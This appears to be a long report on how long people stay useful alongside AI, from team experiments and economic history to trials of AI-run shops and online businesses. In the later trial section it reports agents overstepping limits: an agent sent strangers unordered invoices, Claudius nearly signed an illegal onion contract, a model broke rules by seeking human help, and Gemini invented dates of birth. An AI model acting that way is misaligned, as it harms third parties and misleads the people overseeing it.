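The experiments didn't test the best possible teams. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the human-plus-AI systems. Only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, and their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but not statistically significant. In principle, the best team can never do worse than AI alone, because it can always let the AI work unaided. The negative overall average shows how far ordinary teams fell short of that. The AI systems also date from 2023 or earlier, so the average is weak evidence of how current AI compares with people. People still have to know when to overrule the AI, however.

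### Can people learn when to trust AI?

Most of the experiments gave people little chance to learn how reliable the AI was. A typical participant attended one session of about 30 cases, had no practice and never found out which answers were right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found only ten with experiments that told participants the correct answers.

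Human-plus-AI teams tended to do better in experiments with feedback. Compared with the better of people or AI alone, their effect size was g = 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers (g = 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without). An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, so people may need to see some results before they can tell which explanations to believe.

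Berger and colleagues call the evidence tentative. Both averages are positive, but they are uncertain enough that the true effects could be zero or negative. None of the studies randomly assigned which participants received feedback, so the better results in studies with feedback could come from other differences between the studies.

Learning doesn't necessarily keep people useful, either. In three studies with data on individual cases, participants gradually learned to follow AI that was better than they were, as long as they had informative signals. If a person learns to accept every answer from a better AI, the team no longer does worse than the AI alone, but the person adds nothing. For the team to stay ahead, the person has to learn to recognize the cases where they are right and the AI is wrong.

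Employees should benefit from having far more than 30 cases to learn from, but feedback at work is often slow and incomplete. A radiographer may learn within days whether a biopsy confirmed a suspected cancer, while a manager who rejects a job applicant never finds out how well that person would have done.

### Two medical studies, each missing a group

Two large medical studies from 2026 show that results depend heavily on which groups researchers compare. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) compares its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the AI was right 83% of the time, while physicians with reference materials were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians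 47%.

This compares AI alone with people who had no AI, so it doesn't show how well physicians using MAI-DxO would do. The formula for independent mistakes gives a rough estimate of how much a physician could improve the AI's accuracy. On the very hard cases, the gain would be at most about six points. To improve it at all, the physician would have to choose correctly in at least about 90% of the cases where exactly one of them was right. Simulated cases also leave out parts of a physician's work, such as examining a frightened patient who describes the symptoms confusingly.

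In a Swedish trial, Gommers and colleagues randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read either by radiologists using AI or by two radiologists without it (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*, January 2026). The radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% in the other group, and raised no more false alarms. Between screenings, doctors diagnosed 12% fewer cancers in the AI group, a difference that could be due to chance. In interim results, AI had reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to a January 2026 report by the news site ecancer.

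The trial is strong evidence that AI can improve on usual screening while saving labor. But no group had its scans read by AI alone, so we can't tell whether the radiologists improved on the AI's reading. The Procter & Gamble trial, in which one person with AI did about as well as a pair without it, also had no AI-only group. To find out whether it still needed radiologists for this task, a hospital would have to compare radiologists alone, radiologists with AI, and AI alone on the same kinds of patients.

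### Would people stay useful for as long in firms?

If we count from Deep Blue's victory, human-plus-computer teams kept their lead in chess for at least eight years and, judging by the game against Lobanov, possibly for twenty. If we count from 2003, when Kasparov could still draw with strong programs, the upper estimate falls to about fourteen years. The period could be longer or shorter for firms, because business differs from chess in several ways.

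A firm has many tasks, and people remain necessary until AI can do the last essential one well enough. Suppose the human advantage in each task lasts for a random period of up to 20 years, with every length equally likely. The advantage in a single task would last 10 years on average, but the longest-lasting of ten would last 18 years on average, and the longest-lasting of a hundred almost 20. These figures assume that each advantage ends independently of the others. One improvement in general-purpose AI could end people's advantage in many tasks at once, as neural networks seem to have done for several of the skills that correspondence chess players relied on.

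People should stay useful for longer in running a firm than they did in chess, because AI gets much less feedback on running a firm. The goal of chess never changes, and an engine can play millions of games against itself and learn the exact result of each one. A firm may decide halfway through a project that it wants a cheaper product or different customers, and it can't replay last year with another strategy. People get little feedback too, but they can draw on experience from other jobs and on conversations that no one recorded.

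Small human contributions can also matter more in business than in chess, because business usually has no equivalent of a draw. A slightly better chess plan doesn't change the result if the opponent can still force a draw. But an investment committee that raises the return on a $10 billion fund by one percentage point earns an extra $100 million a year, which easily covers the committee's cost.

But a firm would stop paying for a person's help much earlier than chess results suggest, because a tournament counts only the result, however long a person spends on each move. *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum post on Chess.com, puts the average game in that final at 42 moves. A player who spent an hour on each move would need 672 hours for 16 games, or about four months of full-time work. By the 33rd final, no one won a game that both players finished. Firms would drop the person especially early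 in work where speed matters. For instance, the chance to sell an online advertisement is gone by the time a person has reviewed its price.

AI is also improving faster now than chess engines did. If people remained useful until AI's time horizon had grown a thousandfold, that growth would take about ten doublings, or three years at the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months. Nobody knows the right figure, but the example shows why twenty years in chess doesn't imply twenty years elsewhere. Mathematics may be a closer guide for work that a computer can check. There, AI went from failing almost all of the hardest test problems to solving nearly all of them in about fourteen months.

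An AI-run firm also only has to beat its actual rivals, not the best possible human-plus-AI team. In most of the experiments, people had the final say. If managers insist on the same for decisions where AI is better, their firms could fall behind AI alone, even though people in other roles could still have kept them ahead.

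## How long did firms take to reorganize around earlier technologies?

Existing firms have often needed decades to reorganize around a new technology. American factories began using electric motors in 1883, but motors didn't supply half of the power for their machines until about 1919. AT&T, the largest US company for most of the 20th century, introduced dial telephones in 1919 and replaced its last local operators in 1978. In both cases, firms had to change much more than their machines. If AI requires as much reorganization, existing firms may take years to organize people and AI to work well together, which would make them easier for AI-run newcomers to beat.

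### Electric motors in factories

Before electrification, a factory typically had one steam engine or water wheel, which turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling. Leather belts connected the shafts to the machines. Devine (1983) explains in *From Shafts to Wires* that this system determined the layout of the building. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the production steps. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.

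At first, manufacturers replaced the steam engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. In one Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms. In the 1890s some factories began to give each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, so one department could run without the others. Later they put a motor on every machine and removed the shafts. They could then arrange machines in the order that materials passed between them, and run cranes overhead where the belts used to be. The US Government Printing Office fitted 40 more presses into the same floor area.

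Most of the benefit came from these new layouts. Driving machines in groups typically cut coal use by 20% to 25%, but fuel for power made up only 0.5% to 3% of production costs, so the saving was less than 1% of those costs. By contrast, manufacturers often estimated that electric drive gave them 20% to 30% more output from the same floor space, machinery and workers, according to an engineering professor's 1901 summary. Even so, electric motors accounted for only 25% of the capacity for driving machinery in 1909, rising to 78% by 1929.

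The economic historian Paul David made this delay famous in 1990, when people were asking why computers had done so little for productivity. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) extends his account. For about three decades, output per unit of labor and capital in US manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main industry groups. David and Wright attribute the slow start mainly to old factories that still worked and weren't worth replacing.

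Suppose an old steam-powered cloth mill costs $90 a batch to run. A new electric mill would cost only $75 a batch to run, but its owner would also have to recover $25 a batch for the building and machines, for a total of $100. The old mill stays in business because its owner has already paid for it. When it wears out, a new steam mill would cost $115 a batch in total, so the owner builds an electric one. If factories last 30 years, owners replace only about a thirtieth of them each year.

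Electrification explains only part of the surge in manufacturing productivity in the 1920s. Growth-accounting studies attribute between a quarter and a half of the decade's growth to it. Firms also had another reason to reorganize. The end of mass immigration from Europe had made labor scarce, and hourly pay in industry, relative to prices, was 50% to 70% higher than a decade earlier.

### Was reorganization the main cause of the delay?

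Damron (2025) collected records of individual North Carolina factories for *Gains from Factory Electrification*. The share of the state's cotton mills using electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Mills that switched raised their output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that didn't. Mills that ran entirely on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced only about 1% more, which could easily be chance. This fits David's view that firms had to reorganize to benefit, but it is only suggestive because the comparison of full and partial electrification doesn't adjust for lasting differences between mills, such as better management.

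*Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) presents a stronger challenge to the standard account. It compares power-intensive industries with industries that used little power, in counties near hydroelectric plants and in counties farther away. Within 70 km of a plant, productivity in the power-intensive industries was already growing faster by 1900. By 1920 it had risen about 10% more than in the other industries, beyond any such gap in the counties farther away. Factories near hydropower also reorganized within ten years of electricity's arrival, using more capital per worker and dividing the work among more occupations.

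When Fiszbein and colleagues ignored location and compared only industries, they found the familiar long lag. Factories may therefore have spent much of the national delay waiting for cheap power, which reached many places late because early power lines couldn't carry electricity far. Once factories had it, they seem to have adapted fairly quickly. But the data come mostly from censuses ten years apart, so they can't show whether adapting took two years or eight. Part of the gain may have come directly from cheaper energy.

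Electrification didn't guarantee productivity gains as large as America's. In *Can General Purpose Technology Theory Explain Economic Growth?*, Ristuccia and Solomou compared factory electricity use in the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Japan and found no general productivity gain from it.

### Telephone operators at AT&T

Early telephone operators connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Almon Strowger invented an automatic switch in 1889. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines why AT&T took another 30 years to start using automatic switches and almost 60 more to finish the changeover.

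At first automatic switches weren't good enough. AT&T's trials in the early 1900s neither saved much money nor improved service, and the switches didn't match operators' speed and accuracy until about 1917. By then the company badly needed them, because the work of connecting calls grew much faster than the number of customers. A network with Q subscribers has Q(Q−1)/2 possible connections, or about a billion in a city with 45,000. AT&T worried that it would run out of young women to hire as operators.

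But many other parts of the business relied on the operators. They timed calls and wrote the tickets for billing, helped callers find numbers, and dealt with faults and emergencies. In large cities, callers asked for an exchange by name, but a dial had only digits. AT&T printed letters beside the digits so that callers could dial the start of the name. The company also had to replace telephones and directories, rewire its exchanges or move them to new buildings, teach customers to dial, and get regulators to approve new prices.

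Feigenbaum and Gross model this with a firm in which one task, such as switching, enters the work of every department. Automating a task saves money, but so does using matching technology for tasks that interact. For each department,

cost = 1 − (α/2) × (number of its two tasks automated) − β × (1 if the two tasks match, otherwise 0)

The two tasks are switching and the department's own work, such as billing. A machine saves α/2 on each task, and matching saves β. Suppose the starting cost is $100, a machine saves $20 per task, and matching saves $30.

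| What the firm automates | Cost per department |
|---|---|
| Nothing | $70 |
| Switching only | $80 |
| Switching and the department's own task | $30 |

Automating switching alone raises costs, because the firm loses more from the mismatch than it gains from the machine. Automating everything more than halves costs, though the firm must then buy machines for every department. As in Gans and Goldfarb's model, a firm that considers one task at a time can miss the cheapest arrangement. Here the result comes from the mismatch and doesn't require workers to spend freed time on other tasks.

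Once AT&T had redesigned its system, city size largely determined which cities automated first. A town with 450 subscribers has a hundredth as many subscribers as a city with 45,000 but only a ten-thousandth as many possible connections, so automation saved far less there. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities in the study had at least some automatic switching, compared with 31% of those ranked 101st to 500th and 7% of smaller ones. The last exchange to automate served about 2,000 residents on an island off California.

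AT&T was a regulated monopoly, so a lack of competition may have slowed it. Feigenbaum and Gross argue against this explanation because regulation rewarded capital investment, and because the same change took from 1912 to 1976 in Britain and from 1912 to 1991 in Australia. But state postal services ran the telephones in both countries, so neither case shows how quickly competing firms would have changed.

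Even where AT&T installed dial service, it kept many of its operators because callers still needed them for long-distance calls and information. Its engineers had expected to need 70% to 80% fewer operators, but in cities of up to 100,000 people, dial service reduced the number by nearly half. Total employment in the local telephone industry fell by about 30%, while the number of clerks and mechanics rose. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross found that young women who entered the labor market after the change were as likely to have jobs as young women had been before it. Women who were already operators were more likely, a decade later, to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working.

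### Computers and cash machines

Computers needed no new factory buildings, but firms also took years to benefit from them. In a 2002 study, Timothy Bresnahan, Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt found that computers, new ways of organizing work and new products raised productivity more in combination than separately, and that firms which adopted them tended to employ more skilled workers. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb write in *Similarities and Differences in the Adoption of General Purpose Technologies* that the benefits took several years to appear, which Bresnahan and his colleagues attributed to the difficulty of developing new processes.

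Some organizations waited much longer to benefit. Agrawal and colleagues describe research on US hospitals that adopted electronic medical records. In cities with many health IT workers, hospitals' costs eventually fell. Elsewhere, hospitals still had substantially higher costs and little benefit six years after adoption. A hospital that bought the same software later could therefore be ahead of an earlier buyer if it had better access to people who knew how to reorganize around it.

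Some uses of a technology can also require firms to change more than others. In 2000, US workplaces in small towns were somewhat more likely than those in big cities to use email and web browsers, which required little expertise. Software that connected a firm's purchasing, production and accounts was more common in big cities, where firms could more easily find people to adapt it. Similarly, an employee can start using an AI chatbot in an afternoon, but a firm that lets AI handle orders from start to finish has to change its records, approvals and jobs.

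Cash machines are the usual example of automation that didn't destroy jobs. US banks began to install them around 1970, and each branch then needed fewer tellers. But branches became cheaper to run, so banks opened more of them, and tellers spent more time advising customers and selling services. If each branch cuts its tellers from 21 to 14, a bank needs 50% more branches to employ as many tellers as before. For several decades, growth in branches roughly made up for the cuts, and the total number of tellers rose slightly.

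Since about 2010, however, the number of tellers has fallen sharply as customers have moved to banking online and by phone. A cash machine does one of the tasks in a branch, while a banking app removes most reasons to visit the branch. A forecast based on how well cash machines could do tellers' remaining tasks would have missed this decline. Workers can likewise lose their jobs before AI can do all their tasks, if customers come to prefer a service that doesn't require some of them.

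### When can a firm change one task at a time?

Hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics all spread quickly. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that farmers and doctors could use them without reorganizing their work. For AI, Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2021), in *AI Adoption and System-Wide Change*, relate this difference to how strongly a firm's decisions affect one another. Their example is a retailer that decides what to recommend to a customer and what to keep in stock. Its return is

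R = m × (α × A + γ × B) + (1 − m) × β × A × B

where A is 1 if the recommendation suits the customer and 0 if it doesn't, and B is 1 if the recommended item is in stock and 0 if it isn't. The number m measures how modular the firm is. At m = 1, each good decision earns something by itself (α or γ). At m = 0, the firm earns β if both decisions are right and nothing otherwise.

Say α is $30, γ is $20 and β is $60. Without AI, the shop recommends its bestseller to everyone. The bestseller suits 60% of customers, and the stock manager always has it ready. AI can identify what each customer wants, but the stock manager has a harder time anticipating its recommendations.

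| Arrangement | Average return, modular shop | Average return, interdependent shop |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | $38 | $36 |
| AI recommends, stock manager still expects the bestseller | $42 | $36 |
| AI recommends and the stock manager knows what it will recommend | $50 | $60 |

The modular shop gains $4 from adopting AI for one decision and changing nothing else. The interdependent shop gains nothing that way, because customers get better recommendations for items that are often out of stock. If it also coordinates the two decisions, it gains $24, twice as much as the modular shop. Agrawal and colleagues cite Amazon as a fairly modular retailer, since a customer may buy a convenient product even if it isn't the best match. Stitch Fix chooses clothes and mails them to customers, who return what they don't like.

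We should therefore expect modular firms to adopt AI first and interdependent firms to gain more once they reorganize. But in the model, coordination costs nothing once the firm has set it up. If it cost more than $24 a customer, the interdependent shop would do better without AI.

A single rule can also keep many parts of a system from changing. In their book *Power and Prediction*, Agrawal, Goldfarb and Gans give the example of schools, which set children's curriculum by age. AI that could teach each child at the right pace would add little while the rest of the school still followed the age rule.

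Under this theory, organizations made up entirely of AI systems may have an advantage because a recommending system can pass its prediction to a stocking system immediately, without a meeting or a new job description. If coordination is the main difficulty in reorganizing, AI alone could overtake human-plus-AI teams even where people are still slightly better at some individual decisions.

### Did old firms change, or did new ones replace them?

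Economists have seldom measured how much of a transition came from new firms, but Damron provides a direct count for cotton mills in North Carolina. Of the 136 mills that opened there after 1919, 117 (86%) used electricity. Three of the other 19 had bought old factories, and five were in towns with no electric mill. The great majority of new mills had chosen electricity since about 1915, well before it became as common among older mills.

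Still, older mills switched to electricity too, rather than simply dying out. By 1926, 83% of all the state's mills used it, so the older ones can't have been far behind the new ones. Mills that ran on steam were more likely to switch than those that ran on water, which was very cheap once an owner had built the wheel and dam. Large mills also switched sooner, probably because they could spread the fixed cost over more cloth.

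Electrification varied by region. In 1929 purchased electricity supplied 77% of the power in North Carolina's cotton mills but only 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older. Some Massachusetts mills may have generated their own electricity, so the gap in electrification could be smaller than these figures suggest. Damron thinks the South's late start made electrification easier. An industry can therefore modernize partly by growing in a new region, and a study of surviving firms in the old region would not show this.

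Small telephone companies independent of AT&T were the first to use Strowger's switches, especially in rural areas where they couldn't afford operators around the clock. Yet AT&T still served nearly 80% of US telephones in 1932. It had bought many of its rivals and refused to connect others to its network, and a 1913 settlement with the government had effectively made it a regulated monopoly. Most customers had no other telephone company to choose, so AT&T lost little by adopting the switches slowly.

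AI-run entrants will probably displace old firms fastest where customers can switch easily and new firms need little capital or permission to start. Online translation fits this description much better than electricity supply or hospital care. Like a new mill, a firm built around AI would benefit from having no old system to convert.

### Will AI take as long?

AI should spread faster than electric motors because most firms can rent it over the internet. In the steam mill example, the old mill survived because its electric rival had to recover $25 a batch for buildings and machines. If the rival had to recover only $5, its total cost would be $80 a batch, and it could immediately undercut the old mill's $90. Almost every office already has internet access, which is comparable to being close to a power plant in the study by Fiszbein and colleagues. Their results suggest that the first large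 changes could then come within ten years.

However, low prices don't guarantee quick productivity gains. Computers became cheaper very quickly, but Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) found that the productivity slowdown was worse in the computer era than in the electrical era.

Unlike a motor, AI can help with the reorganization itself. It can rewrite old software, move records between systems, draft new procedures and train staff. This would help most with problems like the hospitals' shortage of IT workers. At AT&T, it might have shortened the search for a way to dial exchange names. But it couldn't have made regulators approve new prices sooner, and customers would still have had to learn to dial.

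Contracts also limit how fast a firm can reorganize. If a firm has five-year agreements with its suppliers and a fifth of them expire each year, it will take five years to renegotiate them all as they expire, however good its AI is. Laws that require a licensed person to sign off on work can last much longer. The firm also has to keep paying to run the old process beside the new one until people trust the new one enough to stop using the old.

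AI's rapid progress may itself delay reorganization. The length of tasks AI can complete has recently doubled every 3.6 months, a pace that amounts to about tenfold growth in a year. A firm that spends a year redesigning its work around today's AI may find the result already out of date. Some managers will reasonably wait, while others will have to reorganize repeatedly. New firms face the same problem but have fewer people to retrain each time.

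The historical timelines also depend heavily on when we start counting. AT&T took 89 years to convert to dial if we count from Strowger's invention. But it had 60% of its network on dial by 1940, 21 years after it started converting, and spent the next 38 years on the rest. If AI followed a similar pattern, most of an industry's output would change hands or methods fairly early, while small or unusual operations would keep people for decades. Dating the replacement of organizations by either the first example or the last would then be misleading.

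These cases also aren't a fair sample of new technologies. Economists study electrification and telephone switching partly because they took so long, and the average would be shorter if it included antibiotics and hybrid corn. The cases support the claim that interdependent work takes longer to change, but we can't take a number of years from them and apply it to AI.

Motors, switches and cash machines each took over a narrow set of tasks, and people still had to design the new system and do everything else in it. Their history is therefore a reasonable guide to how slowly existing firms might move toward the best way of organizing people and AI together. It is a poor guide to how long people would stay once AI could do the remaining tasks too, because no earlier machine could run a firm.

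## Can a firm be built to run without people?

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems ran vending machines, shops and online businesses with real money. Most of these businesses lost money, and people still did some of the work. But a firm designed around AI can choose what to sell and how to sell it, so it can avoid some of the tasks that existing firms do and AI does badly.

### Ways around a bottleneck task

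Suppose an online bookkeeping firm has 1,000 clients who each pay $50 a month. AI sorts a client's transactions for $10 but can't identify what some of the receipts were for. An employee spends an hour a month per client finding out, which costs $30. The firm could avoid employing anyone for this in several ways. It could leave the task out and sell cheaper accounts with the unclear items marked. It could standardize the service by accepting only clients who pay for everything with a company card that records each purchase. It could also pay an outside bookkeeper to do the task, or ask clients to explain their receipts in an app.

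| Arrangement | Clients | Price | Cost per client | Monthly profit | Human work per client |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employ someone | 1,000 | $50 | $40 | $10,000 | 1 hour, by staff |
| Leave the task out | 1,000 | $25 | $10 | $15,000 | none |
| Standardize | 500 | $50 | $10 | $20,000 | none |
| Buy the task from outside | 1,000 | $50 | $37 | $13,000 | 1 hour, by a supplier |
| Move it to the customer | 1,000 | $35 | $10 | $25,000 | 20 minutes, by the client |

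Every alternative is more profitable in this example, but that depends on what customers will accept. If only 200 clients agreed to use the card, standardizing would earn $8,000, less than the original arrangement.

A firm that buys the task from outside can have no employees and still be a human-plus-AI team. Each client's accounts still take the same hour of human work, and if bookkeepers became scarce, the firm would have to pay more for them. Andon Labs, which tests AI by letting it run real businesses, sells this kind of labor to its own AI agents. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven vending machines whose AI managers made all the business decisions but could pay Andon's staff to place orders and restock.

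Moving work to customers can make the product worse. At Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with an AI manager called Luna, a reporter from SFGate had to pick up a telephone and tell Luna what to ring up. Luna misheard "Olipop", a soda, as "lollipop". The reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), found this slower than paying the human clerk at the counter.

Leaving out a task can improve reliability more than years of technical progress. In the earlier example with ten tasks, the stronger AI succeeded only 69% of the time because it was weak at the tenth. Without that task, it would succeed 99% of the time. Suppose the full product sells for $150, and an attempt costs the human-plus-AI team $100 and the AI alone $45, as before. The AI firm would then make as much profit per attempt as the team if its simpler product sold for $87, so it could take over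 the market without matching people at the tenth task.

### How small are AI-native firms?

An AI-native firm is built from the start around what AI can do. In *AI-Native Firms*, Kim and Koning (2026) studied how such firms organize themselves. They used data on each firm's workforce to compare AI-native firms with other startups of the same age and industry. Their sample covers companies that joined the startup program Y Combinator between 2020 and 2024, and other US startups that first raised venture capital in those years.

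The AI-native firms had 25% fewer employees than ordinary startups. Their share of engineers was 13% higher, and their shares of managers and entry-level workers were each about 15% lower. For example, if managers made up 20% of an ordinary startup, they would make up about 17% of an AI-native one. Yet investors valued the two groups of firms about equally, which implies roughly a third more value per employee at the AI-native firms.

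A firm's staff size seems to depend more on what it sells than on which tools its staff use. According to HCAMag's *Will AI-native firms require fewer workers?*, firms that build AI into their products have about ten fewer employees than comparable firms. Kim and Koning also measured firms' use of AI in their own work, which doesn't predict a smaller staff once they account for other differences. One of their examples, FazeShift, automates invoicing and collecting payments with a team of ten, while a conventional supplier would need many more people for the same work. Meyer writes in *The Org Chart Lean Spent Decades Flattening, AI Just Skipped* that the company "never built the department" that usually handles exceptions, because its AI agents do that too.

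The study can't show that AI caused these differences. Founders who want a small team may be more likely to build an AI company, and enthusiasm for AI may have raised valuations. A valuation also reflects what investors expect a firm to earn, not what it produces now. A smaller staff also doesn't prove that less human work goes into the product, since a firm may use contractors or suppliers. These firms still have three quarters as many employees as their peers, so they are a long way from running without people.

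Some technology executives expect much smaller companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman has described a betting pool on the year a one-person company will first be worth a billion dollars. Gupta, Qian and colleagues (2026) examined this idea in *Generative AI and Entrepreneurship*, using data on 94,789 US startups founded between 2018 and 2021. They compared startups whose staff did many tasks exposed to generative AI with startups whose staff did few, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

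If all of a startup's tasks were exposed to AI, its employment fell by 8%, or about one person, since these startups averaged 11 workers. Typical startups had only 31% of their tasks exposed, so by 2025 AI had made them only slightly smaller. More exposed firms also produced more software and were more likely to have high sales. Investors funded more new startups, so total employment hardly changed. The data end in 2025, so we can learn little from them about the effect of the latest AI agents, and one extraordinary company could still differ greatly from the average.

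### Shops with an AI manager

The longest-running trial of an AI-run business began in Anthropic's lunchroom, where the company and Andon Labs set up a small shop run by an AI agent named Claudius (*Project Vend*, 2025). In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and lost money. It sold metal cubes below cost to employees who asked for them as a joke, and The Decoder reports that it turned down $100 for a product worth $15.

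In the second phase, the shop expanded to New York and London and rarely had a loss-making week. Anthropic had introduced newer models, better tools and different instructions together, so we can't tell how much the newer models contributed. One of the most effective changes was a simple rule that Claudius had to look up prices and delivery times before making an offer.

People still delivered the goods, stocked the shelves and corrected Claudius's mistakes. It was ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions, which a 1958 US law forbids. It also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. An employee intervened both times. These errors cost little in an office shop, but a similar one could bankrupt a larger firm.

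Andon Labs then tried a full-sized shop. It signed a three-year lease for Andon Market and gave Luna $100,000. Good Morning America reported early on that rent was about $7,500 a month, spending on stock was $15,000 and revenue was $2,000. After five months, $60,000 remained. Rent for those months comes to $37,500, so a human manager in the same building might also have lost money. But the SFGate reporter found no other customers on a sunny afternoon and little that anyone would need.

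Andon's founder Lukas Petersson told *Fortune* (2026) that its shops have zero human "decision-makers", but they do have human workers. A clerk at Andon Market told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was "almost like I'm running the store". Luna, the shop's AI, tracked deliveries and wrote to suppliers, while the clerks did the physical work and sometimes ignored its instructions. Luna mistook an electrical cover built into the floor for a loose coaster and repeatedly asked them to remove it.

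People also had a part in the shop's best-known management decision, the August 2026 dismissal of a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that Luna recommended the dismissal, and that people reviewed it and carried it out. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the attendance policy it wrote.

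Andon also opened a café in Stockholm, managed by an AI agent named Mona. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) covered it after only two weeks, when many of the customers could have come out of curiosity about an AI manager.

### Online businesses run by the newest models

An online business needs far less physical work, so it is a better test of whether AI can manage alone. In late November 2026, Andon Labs had three of the strongest public models start five businesses each, with $1,000 per business. The models had bank accounts, web hosting, email and card payments, and they had 77 hours to make a profit. They couldn't contact strangers to find customers, had to deliver within 24 hours, and had to offer something that a customer couldn't get by asking a chatbot (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

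| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money, from $18 for one that sold nothing to $503 for one that sold two orders of funeral programs. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little. It concluded that inaction was the most profitable strategy, which Andon attributes more to pessimism than to data, according to 新智元's *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026). It also asked for human help 21 times, though the rules allowed none.

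Claude Fable 5.2 came closer to running a viable business than its rank suggests. It turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. At 4%, its revenue would have been about $1,640. Its five businesses together would have lost only about $70, assuming the extra orders cost nothing to fill. These figures leave out the cost of running the AI.

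That cost can be large. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. They spent about $360 on their businesses and earned nothing, while the AI cost about $2,800. They had fewer rules than in Andon's trial and sent 2,797 emails, many to strangers who complained. After reaching its email limits, one agent sent 50 strangers invoices totaling $12,350 for work they hadn't ordered. The researchers stopped the agent and voided the invoices.

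Starting with an established product didn't help either. Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business* describes a 24-hour trial in which an agent took over a working phone app with 61 users. The agent improved the code but spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. It gained five users, earned no revenue and lost $447.

Finding customers therefore looks like the weakest link in these online businesses. AI does much better when customers come without any effort, as in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation of a vending machine business. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into an average of about $15,500 over a simulated year, up from about $9,600 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models are improving at the parts of the business that the simulation includes.

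The losses in these trials show that in late 2026, AI couldn't reliably start a profitable business alone. But we can't tell from them how far AI is from full replacement, because few human founders would make a profit in three days, and none of the trials gave people, or people with AI, the same money and rules for comparison.

A startup called Skyfall has proposed a longer test. In July 2026 it announced that it would buy a small software or online retail company for up to $1 million and let AI control its prices, marketing, support, finances and operations. The goal is to double revenue within six months, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Those six months would end in January 2027 at the earliest, so the plan isn't yet evidence that AI can run a company. People would also still sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file taxes.

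### Tasks that law and trust reserve for people

Skyfall's list contains tasks that AI could probably do but that the law or a bank expects a person to answer for. Delaware's corporation law requires every director to be human, and Britain's Companies Act 2006 requires at least one human director. An AI can't own property or go to prison, so anyone it harms needs a person or company to hold liable.

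Small formalities can have the same effect. In Andon's trial of 15 businesses, GPT-6.2 Astra wouldn't accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. Some sign-up forms had a field for a date of birth. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to make up a date, and it needed more human help than Gemini 4 Neon, which twice made one up.

A legal requirement limits a firm more if it applies to every case than if it applies once per firm. A firm that doubles its sales still needs only one set of directors, but it needs twice as many approvals if a physician has to approve every prescription. One person could serve as a director of 50 AI-run firms for $100,000 a year, or $2,000 per firm. If each firm also exposed that person to a 1% yearly chance of a $500,000 claim, the price would rise to at least $7,000 per firm. That is still cheap for most firms, though a careful director would also need time to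 check what the AI is doing.

Customers can require a person even where the law doesn't. For example, a family might want a human to be responsible for an elderly parent's care, however good an AI system's record is. A firm can sometimes earn enough trust to drop this requirement by letting people check the AI's work and reducing the checks as evidence builds up.

### How Utah plans to reduce physicians' review

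A 2026 pilot in Utah applies this approach to a task that the law reserves for licensed professionals. It lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions, according to Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Physicians review the AI's decisions for the first 250 patients as they happen and check the next 1,000 afterwards. Later they review a random sample of about 10%, according to the law firm Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*. Dinsmore says the first stage covers 250 renewals for each class of drug, so physicians would have to review many more cases.

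Patients pay $4 per renewal. If a physician's time costs $150 an hour, $4 covers less than two minutes of it, so the service can probably keep this price only if physicians stop reviewing every case.

After five months, the pilot was still in its first stage. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI had recommended renewal in 72% of cases and that physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. The reviewers worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. A 91% agreement rate would not be enough in another Utah pilot, which, according to DevStyler, requires physicians to agree with the AI more than 98% of the time before the first stage can end, and 99% in the second.

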